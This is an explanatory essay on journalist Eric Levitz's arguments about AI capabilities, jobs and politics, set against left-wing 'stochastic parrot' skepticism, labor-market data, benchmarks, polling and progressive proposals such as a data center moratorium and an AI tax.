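# Eric Levitz's argument that the left should take AI capabilities seriously

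## What was the left saying about AI when Levitz wrote?

Eric Levitz is an American political journalist who writes about how progressives should respond to artificial intelligence (AI). Levitz has criticized the left-wing view that AI is mostly hype and has proposed policies for progressives to demand. He worked at Intelligencer, New York magazine's politics site, and by May 2024 was a senior correspondent at the news site Vox, according to the guest list WNYC's *Eric Levitz*. Bunk's *Eric Levitz*, an index of articles with a historical theme, includes a December 2021 article accusing right-wing intellectuals of rationalizing the disenfranchisement of Black Americans and a July 2024 article criticizing Democrats who said that history ruled out replacing Joe Biden as their nominee. Levitz also argues with people on his own political side in the AI columns.

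Much of the left's quarrel over AI turns on one description of how the systems work, so the mechanics come first.

### How developers train a language model

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models.

In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text, much of it from the internet, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so confident wrong predictions get the largest penalties. The software slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats trillions of times.

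The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Kelsey Piper demonstrated this in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. When Piper typed in a question about who was president in 1880, GPT-2 continued the text with an invented president who resigned amid criticism. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old letters. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a weak base model. A bigger one would often get the president right, so the example makes the gap between a base model and a chatbot look wider than it is.

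Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses until it carries out a request instead of continuing its text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the software makes the choices behind the high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from people's preferences or, for math and code, from whether the answer is correct or the program runs. Dan Kagan-Kans, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026), describes the change as a move from predicting the next word on the internet to predicting what response a person would prefer. He adds that developers now train "reasoning" models to work through a problem step by step.

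Piper says it is false that finished chatbots like ChatGPT still just predict the next word. A reader of The Argument replied that every model at every stage is a next-token predictor, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the mechanism, since chatbots still write one token at a time and pick each from a list of probabilities. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities no longer estimate what somebody on the internet would have typed. They reflect which words led to answers that scored well, so "autocomplete" is a poor name for what the chatbots do. Piper overreaches too, by crediting almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behavior to the later stages of training, when most of what it knows comes from the first.

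### From the 2021 paper to "spicy autocomplete"

The phrase skeptics use, "stochastic parrot", is older than any of these chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used it for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding their meaning. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team. The paper makes two arguments that later readers tended to treat as one.

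One concerns meaning. Text is form: marks in a certain order. Meaning, on Bender's account, lies in the connection between those marks and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. A model that has only ever seen the marks can learn which go with which and nothing more. The sense that readers find in its output is sense that they supply themselves, because people assume a mind behind fluent words. In another paper, which Kagan-Kans quotes in Transformer, Bender put it as a matter of logic: training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning." Kagan-Kans seizes on the words "in principle", since they put the claim beyond the reach of any test result. That seems right, and it has a consequence for both sides. A claim that no performance could refute also rules out no performance. A system might lack meaning in Bender's sense and still do somebody's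 taxes. (The premise has aged as well. A model that gets its reward when a program runs is learning from something besides the form of text.)

The other argument is against building ever larger models. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to weigh the environmental damage and expense first, to curate and document their data instead of taking in everything on the web, and to look for research directions other than size. Text from the web carries the prejudices of the people who write most of it, and a model trained on it will repeat them. The expense also shuts out all but rich institutions, while the environmental damage falls on the communities least likely to benefit. These concerns don't depend on the claim about meaning, because energy use and concentrated power would be just as worrying, and probably more so, if the models did understand language.

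At first, the paper's warnings got much of the attention. In March 2021, ENN, an environmental news site, presented it as a study of racism and environmental damage. The story of its publication was also about corporate power. According to *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in the left-wing science magazine Science for the People, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to remove her name from it. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

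Bender and colleagues had said that a model does not know what its words refer to, but popular retellings turned this into a claim about what a model can do. Cory Doctorow, the science fiction novelist and technology critic, published a speech in December 2025 that called AI "just a word guessing program", and elsewhere he called it "spicy autocomplete". Kagan-Kans collected similar claims for Transformer. A writer in The Nation compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5, and a contributor to The New York Review of Books called chatbots plagiarists. The New Republic told its readers that chatbots predict words and cannot think. n+1, a literary and political magazine, credited the models with "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but not with judgment. Tyler Austin Harper had written in The Atlantic the previous summer that they "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand'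 anything at all."

Kagan-Kans chose these sentences to support an argument, and one sentence from each of a handful of magazines is weak evidence about a whole movement. They do show that several editors on the left were willing to print the description as settled fact.

Critics on the left who considered AI trivial had to explain why so much money was going into it. Bender and Alex Hanna called the technology a con in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Doctorow argued that executives must keep the market convinced their companies will grow, and that AI will serve that purpose until the next bubble comes along. In the fall of 2025, n+1 published a forecast that the bubble would burst and that progress, already slowing with OpenAI's GPT-5, would stall. Progress did not stall, and within weeks, as Kagan-Kans points out in Transformer, Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and Anthropic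 released Opus 4.5. Investors can still overpay for a technology that works, as they once did for railways, and Kagan-Kans grants that a crash is entirely possible.

On jobs, Doctorow complained that bosses were firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky" AI. Bender and Hanna told readers that AI would not take their jobs but would make them a lot worse. Kagan-Kans finds this picture incoherent because it has management wanting to fill your role with something that cannot do it. It isn't quite incoherent, since managers can replace a good worker with a bad machine, as some have done with automated phone lines.

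### The complaint that the left had looked away

Kagan-Kans wrote the fullest criticism of these views. The essay opens with a post by Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who thought that the left had "completely abdicated their role" in discussing humanity's long-range future. Kagan-Kans agrees, and compares the autocomplete view to an old climate-denial argument that carbon dioxide makes up too little of the atmosphere, only 0.04 percent, to matter. That argument ignores how carbon dioxide molecules absorb infrared radiation. People who say "It only predicts the next word" similarly play down AI by describing its mechanism instead of measuring its effects. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how large those effects will be.

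In Transformer, Kagan-Kans also gave a partly sympathetic account of why the left took this view. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, told him that the technology industry had spent the previous decade fixated on cryptocurrencies that "appear to be completely useless". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge, pointed to chief executives who say that their product might destroy the world and then build it, which leads newcomers to reasonably conclude that the executives don't mean it. He also said that researchers who expected fast progress left for companies, where the computing power is, so people who listen to universities but not to industry hear mostly from the doubters. Kagan-Kans suspects that this split has made industry too optimistic and academia too skeptical.

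To show what the left stands to lose, Kagan-Kans cites a survey in which 44 percent of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. Dean Ball, until recently an AI policy writer in the White House, said that people who want an active state should be asking how AI could help it deliver services. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember running for Congress, saw a chance to steer private money into the electric grid. Kagan-Kans adds that hardly anyone on the left was working on some larger questions, such as the best form of a universal basic income and treaties to slow a race to superintelligence.

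Kagan-Kans accuses intellectuals and their magazines but exempts most politicians. Bernie Sanders was by then warning about AI, and Bores said constituents were raising worries about its capabilities unprompted. Few of the accused appear in the essay except through quotations. Achiam works for OpenAI, and Ball worked for a Republican administration. Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, soon replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*.

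Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at The New York Times, argued in *The left need sharper AI politics* (2026) that left-wing talk about AI amounted to "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme". By this he meant local opposition to data centers over water and energy, a dismissal of AI's abilities that was "increasingly detached" from the pace of the technology, and appeals to humanist or socialist alternatives with little agenda behind them. He also noticed that people who called AI useless often went on to warn that fascists and plutocrats would use it to oppress the world.

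Most of Douthat's column is a list of questions for the left to answer. Should it defend human jobs even where they are inefficient, for the sake of dignity and bargaining power? Or should it tax AI's wealth and pay everyone an income from it? Some of Silicon Valley's rich seem almost eager for the second arrangement, so Douthat thinks the left should work out its terms early. He and Kagan-Kans differ on human exceptionalism. Kagan-Kans sees little reason to reserve words like "understanding" for humans. Douthat is grateful that progressives appeal to human exceptionalism when they dismiss AI, and only wishes they would hold that belief without the dismissal.

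The left-wing writer Freddie deBoer disputed that AI needed more attention, arguing that nobody has to shout about a big change when it arrives. Douthat replied that the change might arrive as a flood. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer complained that the most extravagant view of AI already dominated the news and that its believers refused to notice.

### A left that did not agree with itself

Garrison Lovely accused the left of neglecting AI about two years before Kagan-Kans and Douthat did, in a cover story for the winter issue on AI of Jacobin, a socialist magazine. The story drew on conversations with about three dozen people and took seriously the possibility that AI systems could surpass humans and even wipe them out. Lovely warned that by failing to engage, the left was giving up a chance to shape the technology. Lovely argued that the division that mattered was between people trying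 to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

Jacobin returned to the subject in July 2025 with an article on labor displacement, in which workers lose jobs or bargaining power because machines do work that people did. *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* acknowledged a reason for suspicion, that companies promising to save money by replacing labor "need us to believe it", but still called for egalitarian policies right away. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, another socialist argued that "generative" is more than a marketing word, because people discover what the technology is for only after its makers release it.

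So the left was divided over AI. A contributor to the LPE Project, a site for left-leaning writing on law and political economy, scolded even Sanders for "parroting the notion that an AI revolution is nigh" while a speculative bubble grew. Sanders still called AI and robotics the most sweeping technological revolution in human history in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 25, 2026 statement from his Senate office. Two weeks later The Nation, source of the calculator comparison, published an editorial that took a very different view. In *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*, vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026) expected AI to "design and define much of our future" and asked who would control it.

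Levitz was writing about AI throughout these months. Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025) came out on December 30, in the same month as Doctorow's speech and before Kagan-Kans's essay. In it, Levitz argued against Democratic operatives who wanted the party to run against AI because voters hate it. That dispute was more about public opinion than about what the systems can do. Vox's *4 reasons why AI (probably) won’t take your job* (2026) followed on March 5, after Kagan-Kans's essay. The column is meant to reassure, and Levitz presents it as a counterweight to "past essays" that had made "the case for alarm" about white-collar work.

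## What does Levitz say AI can do, and what does the left get wrong?

No known column by Levitz directly challenges the left's dismissal of AI. His disagreement shows in what he concedes about the technology while arguing other points, most fully in his March 5, 2026, Vox column on why AI probably won't take your job.

Levitz opens the column with claims that AI models can turn a one-sentence request into working software, condense case law almost instantly, read CT scans more accurately than people can and run complicated office work with little supervision. He is partly voicing other people's views. The passage also includes predictions that AI will make much of the professional class obsolete by the end of 2027 and push unemployment to 20 percent, and he then attributes all this to "many of AI's champions and detractors". But further down he grants nearly the same abilities in his own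 voice. By late 2024, he writes, generative AI could already take over many coding tasks, research and write reports, draft advertisements, check legal documents and compose "terrible music at a near-human level". He adds that it reads medical images faster than any human and, for some cancers, more accurately. Later that month, in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), he suggested that chatbots might repair the shared picture of reality that the internet had broken up.

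Levitz doesn't stop to defend any of this against people who think chatbots only guess words. He takes the abilities as given and asks what they will do to jobs. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Large language models can already do much of what white-collar workers do.
2. Even so, employment has barely moved, and interest rates explain most of the movement there has been.
3. People can keep their jobs by adding something to a machine's output, and some customers want a person anyway.
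4. Nobody has shown that AI is improving exponentially, so the last few years are still some guide to the next few.
5. Mass white-collar unemployment is therefore possible, but nobody should treat it as certain.

Many left-wing skeptics deny the first premise, that the models are powerful, but they could accept it and still doubt the forecasts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, reached a similar view of jobs by doubting the models' capabilities. Marcus (2026), in *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, told business leaders not to rush toward "a future that isn't here yet". That kind of reassurance becomes less tenable as the models get better, while Levitz's can still hold after a good deal of improvement.

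### From predicting words to doing the work

Other writers have addressed the claim that Levitz passes over. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk lists several forms of what he calls "AI denialism" in mainstream coverage. He separates articles that call chatbots incompetent from articles that call them mere pattern-matchers. The distinction is useful because anyone can test whether a chatbot is incompetent by giving it some work. Calling it a pattern-matcher is a claim about what kind of thing it is, and skeptics often infer incompetence from that claim instead of testing for it.

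The argument that a model can't program because it was trained to predict words uses "understanding" in two senses. It assumes that such a model understands nothing and that programming takes understanding. The model may well lack understanding in Bender's sense, but nobody has shown that programming requires that kind. If understanding means whatever it takes to get a program to run, then programming requires it by definition, and the claim that models lack it needs evidence from what they actually do.

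In Transformer, Kagan-Kans quotes a test in which Bender replaces "AI" with a silly acronym, SALAMI, and asks whether the SALAMI understands. The question sounds ridiculous, as she intends. But a question can sound ridiculous and still have an answer, as "did the SALAMI fix the bug?" does.

Training rewards a model for getting a result, however it gets it. Suppose the text is a ledger that lists forty figures and then their total. A model that has learned to add will do well on ledgers it has never seen, while one that has only learned which numbers tend to appear near each other will do badly. Training will therefore keep whatever internal settings do the adding. But you can't tell from the training goal whether a particular model has learned to add, so you have to examine the model itself.

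Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see how it produces text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, they found internal activity that represented the word "rabbit", and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". To test whether this activity affected the line, they altered it. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with the activity for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green". The model was choosing an ending in advance and then finding words that led to it, even though it writes one token at a time. Rhyming is a small feat, and the experiment doesn't answer Bender's question about meaning, but it does show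 that a system can learn to plan ahead from training that looks like mere word prediction.

Piper made a less technical case in The Argument. If a chatbot can only produce likely text, she asked, why will it write something surprising and improbable when a user requests it? This argument is weaker than it looks, because improbable text is likely to follow such a request. Her examples from her own use are better. She needed the old GPT-2 model for her article, asked Claude to find and install it, and had it running within five minutes. Meanwhile, Claude was modifying a video game for her. It had added three dozen minor characters, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error, worked out the cause and fixed it. One of her readers had worse results. Claude added a major feature to his project but also introduced bugs that took a very long time to track down, and he thought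 he had at best broken even. He asked why, if AI was so good at writing software, there was no flood of new software.

Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, wrote that disliking AI leads people to assume it must be incompetent or useless. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is harsher. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he compares liberals and the left to climate deniers, who retreated from "it isn't warming" to "it's warming, but not because of us" and so on. But some of the left's retreat is honest revision. A critic who called chatbots bad at programming in 2023 was describing the chatbots of that year, and should change the claim when the chatbots change.

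### Job losses that keep not arriving

Levitz was arguing against forecasts like that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within five years. Public opinion has moved toward Amodei's view, with 70 percent of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll saying AI would mean fewer job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) cites the poll but also reports the columnist Ezra Klein's finding that economists are quite skeptical of mass joblessness.

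The first of the four reasons in the Vox column is that the expected job losses still haven't happened. US unemployment had hovered near 4 percent for two years. Postings for software developers had risen over the past year, and employment in market research had grown since ChatGPT's release. Customer service lost 10 percent of its jobs from 2023 to 2024, but employment then held steady near its pre-pandemic level. In a KPMG survey, 92 percent of chief executives planned to add staff, and in an EY-Parthenon survey, 69 percent expected AI to leave their workforce the same size or larger.

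Levitz acknowledges that executives have reason to sound cheerful, so he also cites a study of 12,000 European businesses. Firms that adopted AI became 4 percent more productive and did not cut staff in response. This is better evidence than a survey of intentions, but it misses any jobs cut by rivals that lose customers to the more productive firms.

Levitz also reports two findings that point the other way. America's core white-collar industries shrank their staffs by 1.9 percent between November 2022 and January 2026, which is unusual outside a recession, and economists at Stanford found that young workers in AI-exposed fields were losing ground. He blames both mainly on the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022. White-collar job postings started falling a little over a month later, half a year before ChatGPT came out, and fell fastest in 2023, when hardly any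 companies were using language models. Technology, finance and professional services are unusually sensitive to interest rates and are also the industries most exposed to AI.

Levitz says the Fed paused its rate increases in 2024 and started cutting in 2025, but the last increase came in July 2023 and the first cut in September 2024. Hiring therefore tracked interest rates less closely than he suggests, although rates normally take some months to have an effect. The early part of the decline in hiring still came too soon for AI to have caused it.

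The Stanford study is harder to explain away. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in AI-exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. They controlled for shocks to individual firms. If high interest rates make a bank freeze all its entry-level hiring, the freeze affects exposed and unexposed jobs alike, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Interest rates could produce the gap only if struggling firms had singled out young people in jobs that AI can do. The declines were also concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and they persisted when the economists left out technology firms. This version of the study was four months old when Levitz wrote, and he doesn't mention that it controls for firm-level shocks.

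Garrison Lovely, who had earlier accused the left of neglecting AI, wrote about the same research that fall. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) presents the Stanford payroll data as the hard evidence of AI eliminating jobs that had been missing for years. That goes further than the economists did in 2025, when they called their results "consistent with" AI hurting entry-level workers. A relative decline also doesn't show how many jobs were lost, since part of the gap may come from growth elsewhere. Still, the payroll data are the best evidence against Levitz's first reason, and they cover the workers Amodei was talking about.

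The job losses may also just be late. The day after Levitz's column, Fortune (2026) reported on Anthropic research that compared what AI could in theory do in each occupation with what people were using Claude for at work. Use lagged well behind ability. The researchers attributed the lag to legal constraints, the models' limitations, missing software tools and the need for people to review the output, and they expected it to be temporary. If they are right, the lack of much disruption in early 2026 jobs data reflected how slowly offices change and was weak evidence about AI's eventual effect on them.

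Later data on call centers somewhat weaken Levitz's first reason, because he had cited customer service as a field that had stabilized. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. But that is a small fall over nearly three years for perhaps the most threatened office job, and it fits Levitz's description of the overall effects as "remarkably modest" better than it fits a bloodbath.

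### Why a worse translator can keep the job

Levitz's second reason is that workers who improve a machine's output can be worth paying even if the machine outperforms them, so such powerful tools could leave employment unaffected. His main example in Vox is translators. A model translates faster and more cheaply than any human, but a translator working with it produces a better text than the model alone by fixing idioms it translated too literally, adjusting the tone and catching errors that could cause legal trouble.

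AI's effect on translators' jobs also depends on how much more translation people buy as it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If AI doubles the number of pages a translator can finish in a day, the trade needs more translators if customers buy more than twice as many pages, and fewer if they buy less than that. Levitz reports that demand for translation has surged since 2022, and that employment in the field has grown in the European Union and stayed roughly level in the US. In radiology, too, cheaper readings have led to more scans and more radiologists.

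People who build AI also make a version of this argument. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, an interview with the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, recalls Google's James Manyika explaining that tasks are much easier to automate than jobs. Boris Cherny, the creator of the programming tool Claude Code, expected a new profession of "builders" to replace software engineering, with more jobs than before.

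Even if AI still needs human help, a team may need far fewer people. Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of the council's work. He had already upset friends and former colleagues by saying he would choose today's AI systems over 20 staff members. On Levitz's account, the ten are safe because they improve the AI's work. The other 25 would keep their jobs only if the president wanted three and a half times as much economic advice. Levitz sees the same problem in other fields, and says that Americans' appetite for tax advice, compliance audits and contract review "is not infinite". Furman has no payroll data to support his estimate, which he bases on his experience of what the jobs involved.

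Software allows a better check. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of software by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). This partly answers the reader who asked where the flood of software was, since most of the extra code never became extra products. Some step between writing code and releasing it is still slow. If that step is people deciding what to build and checking that it works, the finding supports Levitz on the value of human help. There is less support for his point about demand. Downloads did not rise to match either, so cheaper code hasn't yet revealed a large unmet demand for software like the one he describes for translation.

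Levitz also worries about pay. Once building software takes only instructions in plain English, he writes, programmers' bargaining power may plummet even if they keep their jobs. Revelio Labs found something similar among call center workers in middle-income countries. Half of those who left went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Customers who want a person

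People may keep some jobs because customers prefer human workers. Levitz takes this third reason from the economist Adam Ozimek, who points out that technology could have abolished many jobs long ago. Hotels still hire pianists, though player pianos date from the 19th century. Online booking is decades old, but 67,500 Americans still work as travel agents. People hire yoga instructors when they could follow a video. Levitz also cites his own column, which Vox paid him to write even though ChatGPT would have produced four reasons instantly.

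The travel agents show that a trade can survive, but Levitz doesn't give their number from before online booking, so we can't tell how much of the trade survived. He concedes that consumers rarely care how their apps were coded or their insurance claims processed, and he expects the preference for dealing with a person to matter mostly in sales, medicine, law and entertainment. Call centers suggest another limit, because many callers would rather talk to a person, but the company pays for the call and may prefer the chatbot.

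### How fast the models improve

Levitz admits that his other reasons may count for little if AI is improving exponentially. He compares this kind of growth to the spread of a virus. Almost nobody notices when 32 cases become 64, but if cases keep doubling every couple of days, there are 2.1 million a month later. If AI is improving like that, jobs data from the first few years of chatbots would be of very little use for predicting the next few.

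Levitz's fourth reason is that the evidence for exponential progress is poor. Most of it, he says in Vox, comes from METR, a research institute that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. METR times software engineers on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at least half the time. By early 2026 the latest version of Claude had reached 14.5 hours. Levitz draws on criticisms by Nathan Witkin of New York University. The tasks are tidier than real work, since they require no coordination and few can be ruined by a single mistake, and progress on the messiest ones looked much less dramatic. METR had timed only 140 people, mostly found through its staff's contacts, and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. They often lacked the relevant expertise for harder tasks. About a third of the tasks had published solutions that a model could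 have memorized.

These are real faults, but several of them affect the 14.5-hour figure more than the trend. If the engineers took twice as long as they should have on everything, then every length on METR's chart should be halved. The 14.5 hours would become about seven, but the doubling time would stay the same. The complaint about expertise matters more for the trend. If the engineers were slowest, compared with specialists, on the hardest tasks, then the chart exaggerates the long tasks most and makes progress look faster than it was. Even then, progress could still have been exponential, at a slower rate.

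A different test avoids much of this. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and, without timing anyone's work, counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent, and Levitz could have used that figure in March to support his case. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

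That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, and it badly weakens the fourth reason, because the case for very fast progress no longer depends on METR. The rise can't prove that progress is exponential, because a percentage can't exceed 100 and this one could double only once more before passing that limit. But Levitz allows that steady, linear gains might be enough to make knowledge workers much less valuable, so whether progress is exponential matters less than the first half of his section on METR implies.

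The same scores cast doubt on his point about translators. A client has much less reason to pay a professional to improve an AI's project if it is already as good as the professional's. But in November the best model still fell short on nearly 59 percent of the projects, and someone has to identify which ones.

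## What does Levitz think progressives should demand?

Levitz worries that programmers may lose bargaining power even if they keep their jobs, but he has published no known plan to address this. He has no known position on taxing AI companies' profits, income support for people who lose work, or public ownership of AI. He has not said which safety rules he wants, though he reports that voters want some. Most of his advice is about politics. In December 2025 he warned Democrats against opposing AI outright, and in May 2026 he defended the data centers that Bernie Sanders wanted to block.

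### "Without reservations"

The December column appeared under two titles, *What the public really thinks about AI* and *The political backlash to AI is overstated*. It responds to a Politico report in which Democratic lawmakers and operatives urged their party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI." They reasoned that voters fear for their jobs and blame data centers for their electricity bills, while the Trump administration is too close to the technology industry to act on those concerns. They concluded that the party could unite blue-collar and white-collar workers by opposing the technology itself, and that light regulation and friendliness toward the companies wouldn't be enough.

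Levitz concedes that this may be sound political advice, but he thinks it misreads the polls. He grants that people are uneasy about AI. In June 2025, 50 percent of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10 percent said the reverse. In August, 71 percent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos they were worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. When Gallup asked what the government should prioritize, 80 percent chose rules for safety and data security and 9 percent chose developing AI as fast as possible.

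Other polls in the column show more favorable results for AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm, found 40.1 percent of respondents optimistic and 35.6 percent pessimistic. Navigator, a left-leaning pollster, found 49 percent with a favorable view and 41 percent with an unfavorable one. In Gallup's polling, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI, and 56 percent wanted the government to spend more on AI research. Levitz doubts that a party could act on those wishes while opposing AI unreservedly. The 79 percent figure may not show much goodwill toward AI, since people can fear a technology and still want their country to lead in it. The support for research spending is harder to reconcile with hatred of AI.

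The polls conflict partly because their questions differ. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares Pew's lopsided result with a 2025 Ipsos poll, in which 42 percent said that AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41 percent said the opposite, and argues that the two polls measure different things. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to take their job might tell one pollster that they are optimistic and another that they are "more concerned than excited." People can therefore find a poll to support either the claim that Americans hate AI or the claim that they don't.

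Levitz gives Josh Marshall as an example of this. In Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect*, Marshall noted that fewer than 20 percent of Americans in a Pew poll expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years, and concluded that AI was running "only slightly ahead of child molesters in the public imagination." Levitz points out that only 35 percent in the same poll expected a negative impact, which he says means two-thirds of the public expected a positive or neutral one.

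He is right about the child molesters, but his two-thirds figure is too high. He seems to have subtracted the 35 percent from 100, which counts people who weren't sure as expecting a neutral result. Newer Pew figures, which Salon (2026) reported in June, separate the groups: 16 percent expected a positive result, 40 percent a negative one, and 31 percent equal good and bad, while 13 percent were unsure. So fewer than half expected AI to do at least as much good as harm.

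Levitz's better evidence is that people rarely thought about AI at all. In a December AP-NORC poll, voters listed five problems for the government to work on in the coming year, and just 3 percent mentioned AI, social media or any other technology. In Navigator's survey, 7 percent put AI among their top five issues, and 75 percent of voters had heard little or nothing about new data centers in their communities. A party gains few votes by taking a popular position on an issue that hardly affects how people vote.

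Levitz writes that Democrats "might still be wise to take a more adversarial posture toward AI" because voters are worried and want more regulation. He expects the backlash to grow if too much spending on data centers sets off a financial crash, or if AI causes mass unemployment. But he doubts that either party could, for now, dramatically increase its support by declaring itself unconditionally anti-AI. This position still allows Democrats to regulate AI companies, tax them or make them pay for their own power plants.

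### Halting the data centers

Three months later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on building data centers, the computing facilities that AI runs on. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, had first called for a national halt in October 2025. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea at the time. Sanders took it up in December. By February, Denver's mayor had announced a local moratorium, and Sanders wrote in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people no longer saw the idea as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea".

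The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation", according to *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, described the bill's aim as national safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. The conditions for lifting the ban include government review and approval of new AI products, protection against job displacement, and union labor standards for construction. Other conditions concern electricity bills and the climate.

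Readers of the bill disagree about how much of this Congress would have to pass. The word "comprehensive" suggests nearly all of it, which could take many years. But according to the newsletter Science and Power, the bill, S. 4214, would end the halt once Congress enacted one of eight kinds of law, such as a restriction on what can be built with taxpayers' money. If so, the bill is much milder than its critics claimed. It would also give progressives less leverage, because Congress could pass the easiest of the eight and let construction resume.

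Bernie Sanders's Senate office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". It would probably slow development more than pause it, since companies could keep training models in their existing data centers and build new ones abroad. The bill makes more sense as a bargaining tool, because it would give companies that usually lobby against regulation a reason to want some.

Levitz is not known to have written about the bill, but he has defended the data centers it would stop. His May 18 column, Vox's *Data centers could actually be good for your hometown* (2026), is billed as "the case for the buildings America loves to hate." He admits that data centers can increase local air pollution, but he also makes fun of the growing number of Americans who seem to feel that "the only good data center is a canceled data center." His position and the bill would make an awkward platform,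 but they don't quite contradict each other, because a data center could be good for its host town and Congress might still want a national halt to force the companies to accept rules.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to tax AI and spend the revenue on jobs. He argues that the tax code gives employers what is "functionally a tax break" for automation. An employer owes payroll taxes of 7.65 percent on a $60,000 salary, or $4,590 a year, but nothing comparable on the software that replaces the worker. Casar's tax would fall on the companies that provide AI, at a higher rate for use by big corporations than for use by individuals.

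The tax would discourage layoffs only if AI providers passed it on to employers. If they paid it out of their profits, a manager choosing between a worker and a chatbot would face the same prices as before. But passing it on would also raise the price of AI that helps people keep their jobs, such as the translation software in Levitz's column on why AI probably won't take your job. The revenue would be useful in either case.

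Casar would spend that revenue directly on creating jobs for unemployed Americans. He rejects the idea that a universal basic income could make mass unemployment tolerable, because he thinks most people want the opportunity to work. Americans also preferred jobs to payments in a March 2026 Blue Rose Research poll, in which 54 percent wanted the government to deal with AI unemployment by "creating good-paying jobs" and only 17 percent favored direct income support. A special tax on those who profit from AI had 49 percent support.

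Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project found the questions more revealing than the answers. In *AI could destroy the labor market*, Bruenig (2026) objected to the feeling behind the questions that AI unemployment calls for new policy. His headline continues "We already know how to fix it", and the subtitle is "Stop overthinking this". People who lose their jobs to a chatbot need an income just as much as people who lose them in a recession, and welfare states have long provided one.

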